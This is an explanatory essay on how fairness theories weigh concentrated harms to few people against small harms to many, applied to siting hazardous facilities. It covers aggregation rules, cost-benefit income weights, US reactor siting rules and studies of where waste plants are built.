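The contradiction remains even when Fleurbaey and colleagues weaken the conditions. They limit priority to cases where the worst-off are below a fixed poverty level and the best-off are above some level of affluence, and they limit aggregation to populations above a certain size.

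### What each escape gives up

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Sum, or a prioritarian sum with a fixed α | Limited priority |
| Leximin | Limited aggregation |
| Absolute priority below a poverty line | Limited aggregation, when the gainers are above the line |
| Weights that double with each step down the ranking | Replication invariance |
| Comparing complaints in pairs | Acyclicity |

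A poverty line is the threshold rule again, with trade-offs allowed among people below the line.

Doubling weights give the best-off person a weight of 1, the next person 2, then 4, and so on, so the worst-off person's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. For two people, the distribution (3, 10) scores 16 and (5, 5) scores 15, so the unequal option wins. If each person is duplicated, the equal option wins by 75 to 66. The priority for the worst-off therefore grows with the population. Fleurbaey and colleagues think this might make some sense, because a given inequality leaves more people badly off in a larger population.

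Even a version whose weights fall by only about 1 per cent with each step up from the bottom becomes extreme in a large society. All the people above the thousand worst-off then have a combined weight of about half a per cent of the worst-off person's. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto (2023) gives an example with a million people in which such a rule would forgo tripling the well-being of 999,000 of them to raise one person's well-being from 90 to 100.

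Sakamoto's paper, revised in January 2025, tries to find a better compromise by separating two kinds of aggregation. One requires a fixed number of large gains, say 1,000, to outweigh one small loss in a population of any size. No rule can combine this with limited priority, even without replication invariance, if a gain for everyone always counts as an improvement. The other kind requires the gainers to be a fixed share of the population, such as half. This can be combined with limited priority, and Sakamoto offers a rule that does so:

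score = (1 − λ) × average well-being − λ × total shortfall below a threshold

With a threshold of 5 and λ at 0.001, the valley site lowers the score by 1.5 through the shortfalls alone, because 500 people are each 3 points below the threshold. The city site can never lower the average by more than 0.1, so it scores higher however large the city is. But the score is no longer replication invariant, because copying everybody doubles the total shortfall and leaves the average unchanged.

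The rule can still justify sacrificing an individual when the gains to others are large. With λ at 0.2 and a threshold of zero, it ranks an outcome with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above an outcome with one person at 0 and everyone else at 100. Sakamoto calls such a judgement "morbid" and suggests capping the value of gains, but concedes that large gains to people already above the cap would then be almost worthless.

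Another approach compares individual complaints and chooses the option whose largest complaint is smaller. A person's complaint about an option is how much worse it is for them than the alternative, with extra weight for the badly off. The largest complaint in the valley is far larger than any in the city, so the facility goes to the city. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that such comparisons can form a cycle. If a complaint is the difference between the square roots of a person's two outcomes, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15).

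Measuring each complaint against the best that person could get from any available option removes the circle, but then withdrawing an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Of Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, two think this is unacceptable and one thinks it is acceptable.

### Whether numbers count at all

A more radical response is to deny that losses to different people add up. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines a supply of a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five others who need a fifth each. Taurek sees no duty to save the five, though most people would.

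Suppose first that David owns the drug. Taurek thinks David may keep it, and may fairly answer "Worse for whom?" if told that five deaths would be worse. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five times as much. If David may save himself, Taurek argues, a friend who owned the drug could save him too. But a duty to save the five would not lapse just because the owner liked David, so Taurek concludes that there was no such duty. He thinks someone with no favourites should flip a coin to give all six people an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

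Taurek's step from David to a third party is open to doubt. He also applies it to a choice between one stranger's life and another's arm. If the second stranger may keep their arm rather than save the first's life, he argues, a third party may save the arm for them. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) asks whether some difference between the second stranger and the third party could give only the third party a duty to save the life. An obvious candidate is that only the third party could save it without giving anything up. A planner who lives in neither the city nor the valley is in the third party's position.

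A coin flip also seems a poor way to choose between an accident that kills 1,000 people beside the city and one that kills 5 in the valley. The flip would result in about 500 deaths on average, and Harsanyi's chooser, who does not know which resident they will be, would reject it. Taurek could reply that people do know where they live, and the valley's residents have no reason to accept odds calculated as if they didn't.

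Taurek's argument is more persuasive when the losses are unequal. No matter how many people have a mild headache, none of them has a migraine. Likewise, no one in the city loses more than 0.1, however many people live there. But Taurek does not say that a third party must spare the person with the greater pain.

In a passage that Sakamoto quotes, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a case in which he thinks a large loss to one person outweighs small losses to many. A technician called Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Waiting until the match ends, up to an hour later, would not worsen the injury but would prolong the pain. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, "no matter how many viewers there are".

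Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that Scanlon's conclusion does not depend on Jones being the worst-off person, since many viewers might have worse lives overall. Comparing individual losses therefore avoids one of maximin's odd results, in which 500 valley residents lost 8 points each to spare one miserable city resident a loss of 0.1. Each valley resident has a much stronger claim than the city resident.

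### Adding up only comparable claims

If we always satisfied the strongest individual claim, we would save one person from death rather than any number from paraplegia. Partial aggregation avoids this by adding up claims, but only those strong enough to compete with the strongest claim on the other side. Scanlon has defended a view of this type, and Voorhoeve developed a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014).

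Voorhoeve's later defence, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), gives a test for which claims compete. A claim is stronger the more a person stands to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. The test is to imagine being that person, with as much concern for yourself as morality permits and as little for strangers as it requires. The claim counts if you could then put it ahead of the strongest competing one. Enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, because someone facing paraplegia is permitted to choose their own cure over saving a stranger's life. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because nobody is permitted to let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

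A city resident could hardly insist on avoiding a loss of 0.1 if a stranger would lose 8 instead. The city's claims therefore don't count, and the facility goes there however many people live in the city. The problem with a cutoff is that a small change in each person's loss can reverse the decision. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as large as the strongest one, which here means at least 2 points. If each of the 100,000 city residents would lose 1.9, none of their combined loss of 190,000 points counts. If each would lose 2.1, all 210,000 points count, and the facility moves to the valley.

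Hausman, another philosopher, objects that such a view would make every public health system objectionable, since they all treat minor ailments. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become dangerous, and that people may pay more into a system that treats them, so treating them need not take money from treating serious illness. The two did compete for money in Oregon's Medicaid programme in 1990, where officials outraged the public by recommending, on grounds of cost-effectiveness, that capping teeth take precedence over treating life-threatening appendicitis.

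Critics also object that an option nobody takes can change the choice. Suppose 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh 1,000 cases of paraplegia, but losing a finger is too small a loss to be weighed against a death. If the choice is between preventing the severed fingers and preventing the paraplegia, the rule requires saving the fingers. If a third option is to save one person from death, the rule requires preventing the paraplegia instead, even though that person still dies.

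Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You may choose to live alone rather than offer your spare room to an asylum seeker. But if you had promised the room to a friend who now asks for it, you may no longer keep it empty, though you may still give it to the asylum seeker instead. The promise rules out living alone even if you break it by giving the room to the asylum seeker.

*Always Aggregate* (Horton, 2018) raises a harder problem about combining groups, which the same exchange rates can illustrate. Suppose a controller can prevent either 1,000 cases of paraplegia or the loss of a billion fingers in one emergency, and either one death or two in another. If it handles the emergencies separately, it saves the fingers and the two lives. Now suppose it must choose between helping both of those groups and helping both of the others. The fingers no longer count, because there is a death on the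 other side. The controller is left to weigh two deaths against one death and 1,000 cases of paraplegia, and it helps the groups it would have passed over before. Its decisions therefore depend on whether it handles the emergencies separately or together.

In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart denies that this is fatal. Hart observes that the various accounts of which claims count all give importance to the personal perspective and to how competing claims affect it. On such accounts, it is less surprising that adding a death to the comparison changes what people can reasonably ask for.

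Repeated decisions cause similar trouble. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses cases involving risk to argue that no partially aggregative view is adequate, and Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same kind of argument works without risk. Suppose a controller can spare one valley resident a loss of 8 by taking 0.1 from each of 100,000 city residents, and it does this fifty times, for a different valley resident each time. Each decision looks right under partial aggregation, but together they halve the well-being of everyone in the city to help fifty people. Had the controller considered all fifty at once, the loss of 5 to each city resident would surely have been large enough to count, and it would have refused.

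Wu responds by rejecting the principles that link separate choices over time, partly because they conflict with common intuitions about personal prerogatives and about options that are roughly on a par. That may be reasonable for a person who faces one rescue, but a controller that makes thousands of similar decisions would need to record what it has already taken from each person. Otherwise, the small losses it imposes could add up and ruin the city.

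### Rules that switch

Another family of rules uses maximin in some circumstances and the sum in others. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, built one on the earlier proposal by Williams and Cookson. It switches when the gap between people exceeds a chosen amount, Δ:

score = (*n* − 1)Δ + *n* × *w*ₘᵢₙ + the sum of max(0, *w*ᵢ − *w*ₘᵢₙ − Δ)

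Here *n* is the number of people and *w*ₘᵢₙ is the well-being of the worst-off. Apart from a constant, everyone within Δ of the bottom counts as though they were at the bottom, and everyone higher up counts at their own level minus Δ. Hooker and Williams like that Δ is in the same units as well-being, so people can debate it directly. They suggest showing stakeholders what different values of Δ would do in typical cases, then choosing one and applying it consistently.

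For the two sites, any Δ above about 0.06 puts the facility in the city. At 0.1 or above, it stays there however large the city is. But the valley loses this protection once it is far enough behind. Suppose Δ is 5 and the valley is already at 2, while the city is at 10. A second facility would take 1 point from each valley resident or 0.1 from each city resident. The gap exceeds Δ either way, so the rule chooses the site with the smaller total loss, which is the valley, at 500 against 10,000 for the city. Hooker and Williams had in mind patients whose treatment uses vast resources for little benefit, where it makes sense to stop at some point. It makes much less sense to impose a further loss on people because they are already worse off.

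*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* makes the switch depend on how well off society is overall. In its simplest version, a welfare score *v* between 0 and 1 also serves as the weight on the worst-off person:

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × minimum

The score appears on both sides because the rule and the level of welfare depend on each other. In the paper's example, there are enough ventilators for half the patients. A ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 10 to 20 per cent for weak patients and from 50 to 100 per cent for strong ones.

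| Weak patients | Policy | Average survival | Lowest survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of patients | Weak first | 67% | 20% | 0.456 |
| 10% of patients | Strong first | 71% | 10% | 0.441 |
| 30% of patients | Weak first | 51% | 20% | 0.389 |
| 30% of patients | Strong first | 63% | 10% | 0.412 |

The weak get priority only when there are few of them, because protecting them all then requires relatively little from the others.

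The paper also describes the reverse pattern, in which the worst-off get more priority when society is doing badly. An extreme version applies maximin until everybody is above a floor, then maximises the average. With a floor of 5, this rule puts the facility by the city. It seems a better fit for hazards than either the triage version or Hooker and Williams's rule, because it protects people most when they have least. Like any threshold rule, though, it has a sharp cutoff.

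### Risk before the event and harm afterwards

So far the losses have been certain, but most hazards impose a risk. Suppose a facility would give each of 100,000 residents a 1-in-10,000 risk of death if built beside the city, or each of 500 residents a 1-in-500 risk if built in the valley. The expected number of deaths is 10 at the city site and 1 at the valley site. Choosing the valley saves nine lives on average, but each person exposed there faces 20 times the risk that a city resident would have faced.

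In an ex ante judgement, we assess each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die. A valley resident then has a claim 20 times as strong as a city resident's, and if we compare claims one against one, the facility goes to the city. In an ex post judgement, we assess what people eventually suffer. Whoever dies loses a life, wherever they lived, so the strongest claims are equal. If the number of these claims can break the tie, the facility goes to the valley. For a partial aggregator who judges ex ante, the choice depends on whether a claim one-twentieth as strong is strong enough to count.

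Ex ante judgements can change when only the available information changes. Suppose exactly ten city residents would die from the facility, and a genetic test could identify them. Before the test, each resident has a 1-in-10,000 risk. After it, ten people face certain death and have the strongest claims, so the facility moves to the valley. A planner who wanted to keep it by the city would have a reason not to test anyone.

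Ex post judgements can be too restrictive. If a vaccine would spare millions of people a week of illness but kill one of them, the person who dies has a far stronger complaint than anyone else, even though everybody might have gladly accepted the risk. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that different cases call for different approaches, and that prior risk is the right measure when the claims of the people affected don't conflict at the time of the decision. The vaccine case might meet that condition, but the claims of the city and the valley conflict from the start.

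A lottery between the sites changes people's prior risk without preventing any harm that the best site would not have prevented.

| How the planner chooses | Risk to a city resident | Risk to a valley resident | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the city | 1 in 10,000 | None | 10 |
| Always the valley | None | 1 in 500 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 |
| Lottery that equalises risk | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 10,500 | 9.6 |

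A coin flip gives both places the same chance of being spared, but a valley resident still faces 20 times the risk. To equalise the risk, the lottery has to pick the city 20 times out of 21, which saves hardly any more lives than always choosing the city. Someone who judges ex post would see no point in either lottery, because always choosing the valley leads to fewer deaths.

The draw also creates a difficulty for ex ante judgements. If the valley loses, its residents face the same 1-in-500 risk they would have faced without a lottery. A controller that then recalculated everyone's risk would find their claims the strongest and move the facility to the city, so the lottery only works if the controller sticks to the result.

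Lotteries do better when there are several similar places to choose from. If 20 valleys of 500 people were equally suitable, a draw among them would give each valley resident a 1-in-10,000 risk, the same risk a city resident would face if the facility were beside the city. The expected number of deaths would still be one.

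## How governments count people in appraisal and siting rules

Governments mostly appraise projects by adding up their effects in money. Nuclear regulators prefer thinly settled land and also limit the dose any one person could receive. Official rules include no lotteries between sites and nothing as elaborate as partial aggregation. The documents that set out these rules are good evidence of what officials have to calculate, but much weaker evidence of who bears the burden, which depends on how officials apply the rules and on what else influences the decision.

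### Adding up money

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on each effect of a proposal and subtracts total costs from benefits. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraisal, calls the result net present social value, which analysts normally calculate for the United Kingdom as a whole. The calculation resembles the sum rule, but it adds pounds instead of points of well-being, and two people who suffer the same harm can contribute different numbers of pounds.

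The difference comes from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to gain or avoid an effect. Analysts often estimate it when the effect has no market price, for example by comparing prices of houses near a park with prices of those farther away. People with less money can't offer as much, however strongly they feel.

Suppose a waste plant must go in one of two districts. Households in the first have the national median income of £40,000, and households in the second have £20,000. Each would pay 1 per cent of its income every year to keep the plant away. If the first district has 1,000 households and the second has 1,500, the totals are £400,000 and £300,000, so the plant goes to the poorer district even though more people live there. The poorer district would need more than 2,000 households to send the plant to the first.

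Asking people how much compensation they would accept can give a very different answer from asking how much they would pay. HM Treasury describes the value of travel time as either what people would pay for a shorter journey or what they would require to put up with a longer one. The two figures may be close for a few minutes on a train but far apart for the loss of a home, because a family's income limits how much it can pay but not how much compensation it can require.

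British appraisal rules value some effects equally for rich and poor. The standard values for preventing a death or gaining a year of healthy life are averages from representative samples of the population, so preventing a death counts the same in a poor town as in a wealthy one. An appraisal of fatal risks is therefore close to a headcount, which protects large poor populations but not small ones. But for land and buildings, analysts start from market prices, which HM Treasury notes are typically higher in urban areas. A project that destroys buildings therefore tends to look cheaper in the countryside, because there are fewer buildings and each is worth less.

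Economists usually defend the unweighted total by noting that when it is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But as with the sum rule, nothing requires the winners to pay, because HM Treasury treats compensation as a transfer that leaves the total unchanged.

The total is only one part of the decision. HM Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, and asks for a summary table that includes the effects on different groups and places. Analysts may also calculate a separate total for one town or village, provided they show the national total beside it. A minister could therefore notice the valley's loss, but the guidance sets no maximum loss per person.

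### Weighting by income

HM Treasury's correction for differences in income is a distributional weight on each group's gains and losses:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An exponent of 1.3 means that a 1 per cent rise in income lowers the value of an extra pound by about 1.3 per cent.

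The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted the same formula in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. Viscusi reports in *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* that OMB set the exponent at 1.4.

| Group's median income, relative to the national median | UK weight (1.3) | US weight, 2023 version (1.4) |
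|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6.06 | 6.96 |
| Half | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.41 | 0.38 |

In the waste plant example, the poorer district has half the national median income, so its £300,000 becomes about £739,000. The plant now goes to the other district, and would still go there if the poorer one had only 813 households.

With an exponent of 1, every household would have counted equally here, because willingness to pay was proportional to income. At 1.3, a household in the poorer district counts 1.23 times as much as one in the richer district. The right exponent is uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for essentially the same quantity when discounting future costs and benefits, but cites studies that estimate it at 1.3 and 1.5. Raising the exponent from 1.0 to 1.5 increases the weight for a group with half the median income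 from 2 to 2.83.

These exponents look like α, but α applies to well-being itself, while an income weight estimates how much well-being a pound buys. Even perfectly accurate income weights would therefore produce only the plain sum rule.

Viscusi, who had already recommended dropping the weights as one of OMB's peer reviewers, objects that weighting means abandoning the test of efficiency, and complains that OMB put so large a change in a footnote. An economist might worry because, under the 2023 weights, a regulation that cost people on the median income $2 for every $1 it gave to people on half the median would pass, since the $1 counts as $2.64. Giving the poorer group the $2 directly would help them more, unless over half of it were lost in the transfer. That is a good argument for leaving redistribution to taxes and benefits when money can compensate for the harm. It is less convincing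 when the harm is a higher risk of cancer, or when nobody intends to make the transfer.

The American weights did not last long. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) records that OMB issued the new Circular in November 2023, applied it to proposed rules from March 2024, and rescinded it in February 2025, reinstating the 2003 version. The White House list of memoranda dates the rescission to 12 February. OMB's director then revoked the companion guidance on federal spending programmes, which had the same weights, and restored its 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Even before the reversal, agencies had to produce the traditional unweighted estimates.

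The reversal also changed which people agencies count. Under the 2023 version, agencies could include effects on foreigners living abroad in some cases. The 2003 version focuses on US citizens and residents, according to Hay and Xie (2023), who compared it with the draft of its replacement.

The British weights remain in force. HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 5 February 2026 and withdrew the earlier editions. Analysts who use weights must now also show the unweighted results. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* notes that the new edition has no major new guidance on place-based analysis, which HM Treasury has left to further research and pilots.

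Analysts do not necessarily use the formula in the guidance. In *Distribution Incidence Research*, a report for the Department for Transport, Batley (2026) finds the case for weights persuasive but says that governments rarely use them in official work and that transport officials do not use them at all. Only a handful of British transport models separate travellers by income, and the survey data are too coarse for small areas. It is also hard to tell who finally benefits. If a faster train service raises rents near the station, landlords may gain instead of the low-income commuters whose weight the analyst applied.

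### Small groups that are not poor

Income weights protect the valley only if its residents are poor. Suppose each point of well-being lost in the siting example is worth £1,000 to the person who loses it, so the total loss is £10 million at the city site and £4 million at the valley site. If both places have the national median income, both weights are 1 and the facility still goes to the valley. It would go to the city only if the valley's weight were above 2.5, which requires an income below 49 per cent of the national median under the British formula, or 52 per cent under the American one.

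If the valley's residents are better off than average, the weights make their position worse. At twice the median income, their £4 million counts as only £1.6 million, so a town of just over 16,000 people on the median income could outweigh them. Without weights, it would take a town of 40,000.

Using the median also hides poor people within a group. If 200 of the valley's 500 residents are destitute and the other 300 have the national median income, the group's median equals the national median, so the group gets a weight of 1. Analysts could treat the 200 as a separate group, but they would need the kind of local income data that Batley found lacking.

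The formula's weights also do not depend on how much each person loses. A household on £40,000 that loses half its income has a weight of 1 for the whole £20,000. Yet the reasoning behind the formula implies that each further pound lost hurts more than the one before, and that the last counts 2.46 times as much as the first. Adding up the loss pound by pound makes it equivalent to about £30,800. If a project could take either £20,000 from each of 500 such households or £100 from each of 100,000, the formula would value either loss at £10 million. The pound-by-pound calculation makes the concentrated loss about 54 per cent worse. An appraisal could therefore give some weight to the size of each person's loss without any new principle of fairness, though enough small losses would still outweigh a concentrated one.

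### Population limits for reactors

American reactor siting rules address the number of people exposed separately from each person's exposure. In a hypothetical accident, a person at the edge of the exclusion area, the land the operator controls, must not receive more than 25 rem during the worst two hours. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem is about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. The same limit applies over the whole course of the accident at the outer edge of the surrounding "low population zone." Neither limit depends on how many people live nearby.

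NRC guidance also sets a density benchmark of 500 people per square mile, which staff apply to the average over any distance out to 20 miles, not just the full 20. The average includes a weighted count of visitors, and the benchmark applies around the time of the plant's approval. A separate rule requires a minimum distance from the nearest densely populated centre of more than 25,000 residents, so a town of 24,000 doesn't trigger it.

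The valley would pass the density test. Even if all 500 residents lived within a mile of the reactor, the density there would be about 160 people per square mile, and over the full 20 miles it would be less than one. The dose limits would protect each resident as much as they would protect someone in a city. But many sites may meet those limits, and among them the preference for low density favours the valley. The rocket launch rules work in much the same way, with a fixed limit for each individual and the total mattering once that limit is met.

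A 20-mile radius makes less sense for a small reactor that could release much less radioactive material. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2023) therefore introduced an alternative, and the NRC (2024) issued the final revision the following February. The density limit stays at 500 people per square mile, but it applies only out to twice the distance at which a person could receive 1 rem in the month after an accident. If that distance is one mile, the limit applies within two miles of the reactor. At the maximum density, about 6,300 people could live in that area, compared with about 630,000 within 20 miles.

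This resembles partial aggregation, because people whose possible dose is small enough no longer affect the test, however many there are. The rules on the exclusion area, the low population zone and the distance from larger towns remain. A reactor could therefore be much closer to a city, but not in the middle of one.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* argues that the Commission should go further in reconsidering density criteria for advanced reactors, as part of the risk-informed approach that Congress ordered in 2019. The Commission's pending proposal to allow denser sites would do this and make it easier to put a reactor near the people who use its power. It would also replace a fixed number, which anyone can check with a map and census data, with a comparison of risks and benefits that depends on how analysts value each effect.

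In 2026 the NRC was also reconsidering the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that harm rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Under this model, tiny doses to many people can add up to a large harm. Suppose an accident would give 0.1 rem to each of 100,000 city residents or 10 rem to each of 500 valley residents. The total doses are 10,000 and 5,000 person-rem, so under the linear model an accident at the valley site would do less harm. If doses below 1 rem were harmless, an accident at the city site would harm nobody, and the reactor should go there. The valley would then be spared because of how low doses affect the body, even though nobody had changed their view of fairness.

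The same review covers the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". A dose limit only stops exposures above it, while this requirement also gives operators a reason to reduce exposures below it. Without it, a small population near a reactor would have little protection from those legal exposures.

### Opposition as a siting criterion

Planners have sometimes been frank about political considerations. Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, summarised discussions at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, about how to choose sites for nuclear facilities. The resulting list had eight objectives, including these four:

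- Minimise individual exposure, meaning the highest dose to any one member of the public.
- Minimise population exposure, meaning the total dose across everyone.
- Minimise "opposition density".
- Minimise cost.

Baecher links individual exposure to equity and population exposure to efficiency. The other two objectives correspond to power and money, so the list separates the possible reasons for choosing a remote site. A planner judging sites by opposition density might choose a large but disorganised town over a wealthy valley with good lawyers.

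The case for including opposition came largely from Professor Perloff, who had spent thirteen years in Washington and thought that decision-makers cared most about avoiding unexpected and politically damaging reactions. Baecher proposed measuring opposition by the delay that protests might cause and the chance of having to redesign the plant. A planner who ignored these might never get anything built, but they measure how much trouble people can cause, which can differ greatly from how much harm they would suffer. A site could therefore score very well on this measure even if it placed a heavy burden on people nearby, as long as they didn't protest.

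Baecher also considered including residents' views on whether development was desirable. One option would have counted economic development as a loss wherever local groups opposed it. Baecher finally recommended measuring only how well a project fitted national settlement policy, arguing that such policy already reflected a much wider set of goals. Local people would then affect the result mainly through their ability to cause delay.

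Baecher's paper shows that specialists regarded opposition as a legitimate objective in its own right. However, it gives one author's view of a discussion and does not show that any government used the list.

*Trying to Make an Unwanted Facility Palatable*, a paper by Metz from Argonne National Laboratory in the early 1990s, describes the desired host for a nuclear waste facility as rural, with a low population density and suitable environmental conditions. Metz treats the "negligible voting power" of rural communities as an obstacle to accepting a facility. State politicians saw little reason to let these communities benefit, and could intimidate those interested in the jobs, schools and clinics on offer. A lack of power can therefore stop a community from accepting a facility as well as from refusing one. Metz wanted communities to control the decision, but also wanted them to discuss their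 economic future before the safety of the technology, an order that would help anyone trying to find a site.

The United States had been testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific, which was slow and expensive, and the Korean War added to the pressure for a site at home. In December 1950, after officials had considered places in New Mexico, Utah and North Carolina, President Truman approved the use of part of a bombing range north-west of Las Vegas. Officials chose the Nevada site partly because few people lived nearby, prevailing winds would carry fallout away from Los Angeles, the federal government controlled the land, and the site was reasonably easy to reach from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

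The first two reasons concern population exposure. A low population density reduces the number of people downwind, but it does not limit each person's dose, which depends on the explosion, the weather and the distance. Access from Los Alamos and federal control of the land both saved time and money, and federal control also meant that the government had no private landowners to buy out or persuade. Since all these reasons favoured the same place, we cannot tell from the official explanation whether the government would still have chosen Nevada if its residents had been just as few but better able to object.

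## Statistical studies of where hazardous facilities are built

Studies of hundreds of facilities can separate the effect of low population from that of weak opposition better than a single case like Nevada, because they include crowded districts with little political power and thinly settled ones with a lot of it. Most American hazardous waste plants are in metropolitan areas, often in poor neighbourhoods. This pattern is hard to explain by headcounts, since planners who mainly avoided people would put hazards where few people live, whether rich or poor.

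### Waste plants and their neighbours

Much of this research goes back to a 1987 report by the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, which compared American zip codes with and without a hazardous waste facility. Mohai and Saha (2007) recount in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste* that the average non-white share was 23.7 per cent in zip codes with a facility and 12.3 per cent in the rest. In 1994 a team led by Douglas Anderton compared census tracts, which have about 4,000 residents each, and found a slightly lower Black share in those with a facility. But the team looked only at metropolitan areas that already had a facility, which excluded rural areas and many cities.

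Mohai and Saha argue that comparing census tracts or zip codes misclassifies many people as living near or far from a hazardous facility. They mapped 608 commercial facilities that took in waste from elsewhere in the early to mid-1990s. Nearly half were within a quarter of a mile of the edge of their tract, so people just across the boundary counted as living far away. The tracts also ranged from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, so people in the largest could count as living nearby when they lived far from the facility. Mohai and Saha therefore measured distance from each facility.

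| Who counts as a neighbour | Non-white share near facilities | Non-white share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the tract with the facility | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Everyone in tracts mostly within a mile | 46.2% | 24.0% |
| People in a one-mile circle, estimated from the area of each census unit inside it | 43.2% | 24.0% |

The difference in poverty also grew, from half a percentage point between tracts with and without a facility to 7.6 points between tracts mostly within a mile of one and the rest. After Mohai and Saha accounted for income, education and occupation, race did not predict where facilities stood in the tract comparison, but the Black and Hispanic shares of the population both did when they used distance. That could reflect deliberate targeting, or housing discrimination that stops people from moving away.

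These percentages are themselves headcount-weighted, because Mohai and Saha pooled everyone who lived near any facility. Suppose one plant has 9,900 neighbours, half of them non-white, and another has 100 neighbours, all white. The pooled non-white share is 49.5 per cent, while the average of the two plants' shares is 25 per cent. Mohai and Saha preferred pooling because averaging gives thinly populated neighbourhoods more influence. Pooling makes sense for describing the typical neighbour, but even a very heavy burden on a remote hamlet would barely affect the result.

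### The price of a protest

Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, compared three explanations for why exposure differs by race. Polluters or politicians might discriminate, some residents might be willing to pay more for clean surroundings, or some communities might be more likely to organise against a polluter. Hamilton used the capacity plans of commercial hazardous waste firms for 1987 to 1992. Zip codes where the firms planned a net expansion were on average 25 per cent non-white, compared with 18 per cent for those where they did not. The best predictor of which areas the firms chose was how likely residents were to raise a firm's costs through collective action.

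Suppose a firm could expand in either of two neighbourhoods, with land costing $2 million in both. Delays from a protest would cost another $10 million, and the firm puts the chance of a protest at 60 per cent in one neighbourhood and 20 per cent in the other. Its expected costs are $8 million and $4 million, so it expands where a protest is less likely, even if ten times as many people live there. The firm can make this choice without disliking the residents or counting them. This is a private company's version of "opposition density", which Baecher listed as a siting objective.

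Because Hamilton studied expansion plans, people who moved in after an expansion can't explain the difference, although some may have arrived after an earlier facility opened. Measuring the capacity to protest is harder. Mohai and Saha note that data on political activity are hard to get for small areas, so researchers, including Hamilton, have used education and occupation as substitutes, which also reflect income. If a neighbourhood with many lawyers has no waste plant, the reason may be that residents would sue or that land there costs too much.

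### Whether the people or the plant came first

A plant surrounded by poor people may have been built in a poor neighbourhood, or it may have made the neighbourhood poor by lowering rents and driving away people who could afford to leave. A planner could therefore treat existing residents fairly when choosing a site and still end up with an unequal pattern decades later.

Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, examined whether 319 commercial hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995 were built in areas that were already disproportionately poor and non-white, or whether the areas became so afterwards. For each five-year group of facilities, they compared people living within 3 kilometres with everyone farther away, using the census closest to the opening date. They also tracked the same areas through other censuses from 1970 to 2000. The areas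 already had disproportionately many poor and non-white residents when the facilities opened. The gaps mostly widened afterwards, as white residents left and Hispanic and Asian residents moved in, but where earlier census data were available, they showed that these changes had usually begun before the facility opened. Black residents showed little net movement. Mohai and Saha suggest that neighbourhoods in transition attract facilities, perhaps because people who have just arrived or are about to leave are harder to organise.

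Mohai and Saha conclude that discrimination and a search for the "path of least resistance" best explain the pattern. In four of the six periods, areas with more professionals and managers were less likely to get a facility. But the results for race are less consistent than the conclusion implies. Once they controlled for property values, education and occupation, neither the Black nor the Hispanic share predicted more facilities in 1971–75, and only the Asian share did in 1991–95. Property values had no clear effect until 1980, but from 1981 facilities tended to go where values were lower, as they would if firms wanted cheap land. The sample includes only facilities still operating in 1999, so it omits any that residents had forced to close by then.

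There is fairly strong evidence that these plants were built in areas that were already disadvantaged, rather than in areas that became disadvantaged because of them. The evidence on why is weaker. It is weakest on whether headcount played a part, because neither of Mohai and Saha's main statistical models included population density.

### Hazards in crowded districts

Of the 608 facilities in the 2007 study, 519, or 85 per cent, were in metropolitan areas, where close to four-fifths of Americans lived at the time. Metropolitan areas include a good deal of farmland, so this alone doesn't show that the plants had many neighbours.

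Tract size is more informative. A tract can lie mostly within a mile of a facility only if it covers less than about 6.3 square miles. With an average population, it would have at least 640 people per square mile, above the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of 500 for reactor sites. Mohai and Saha found more poverty and a higher non-white share in these compact tracts than in the large tracts that also had facilities. Many poor people near waste plants therefore live in fairly dense places.

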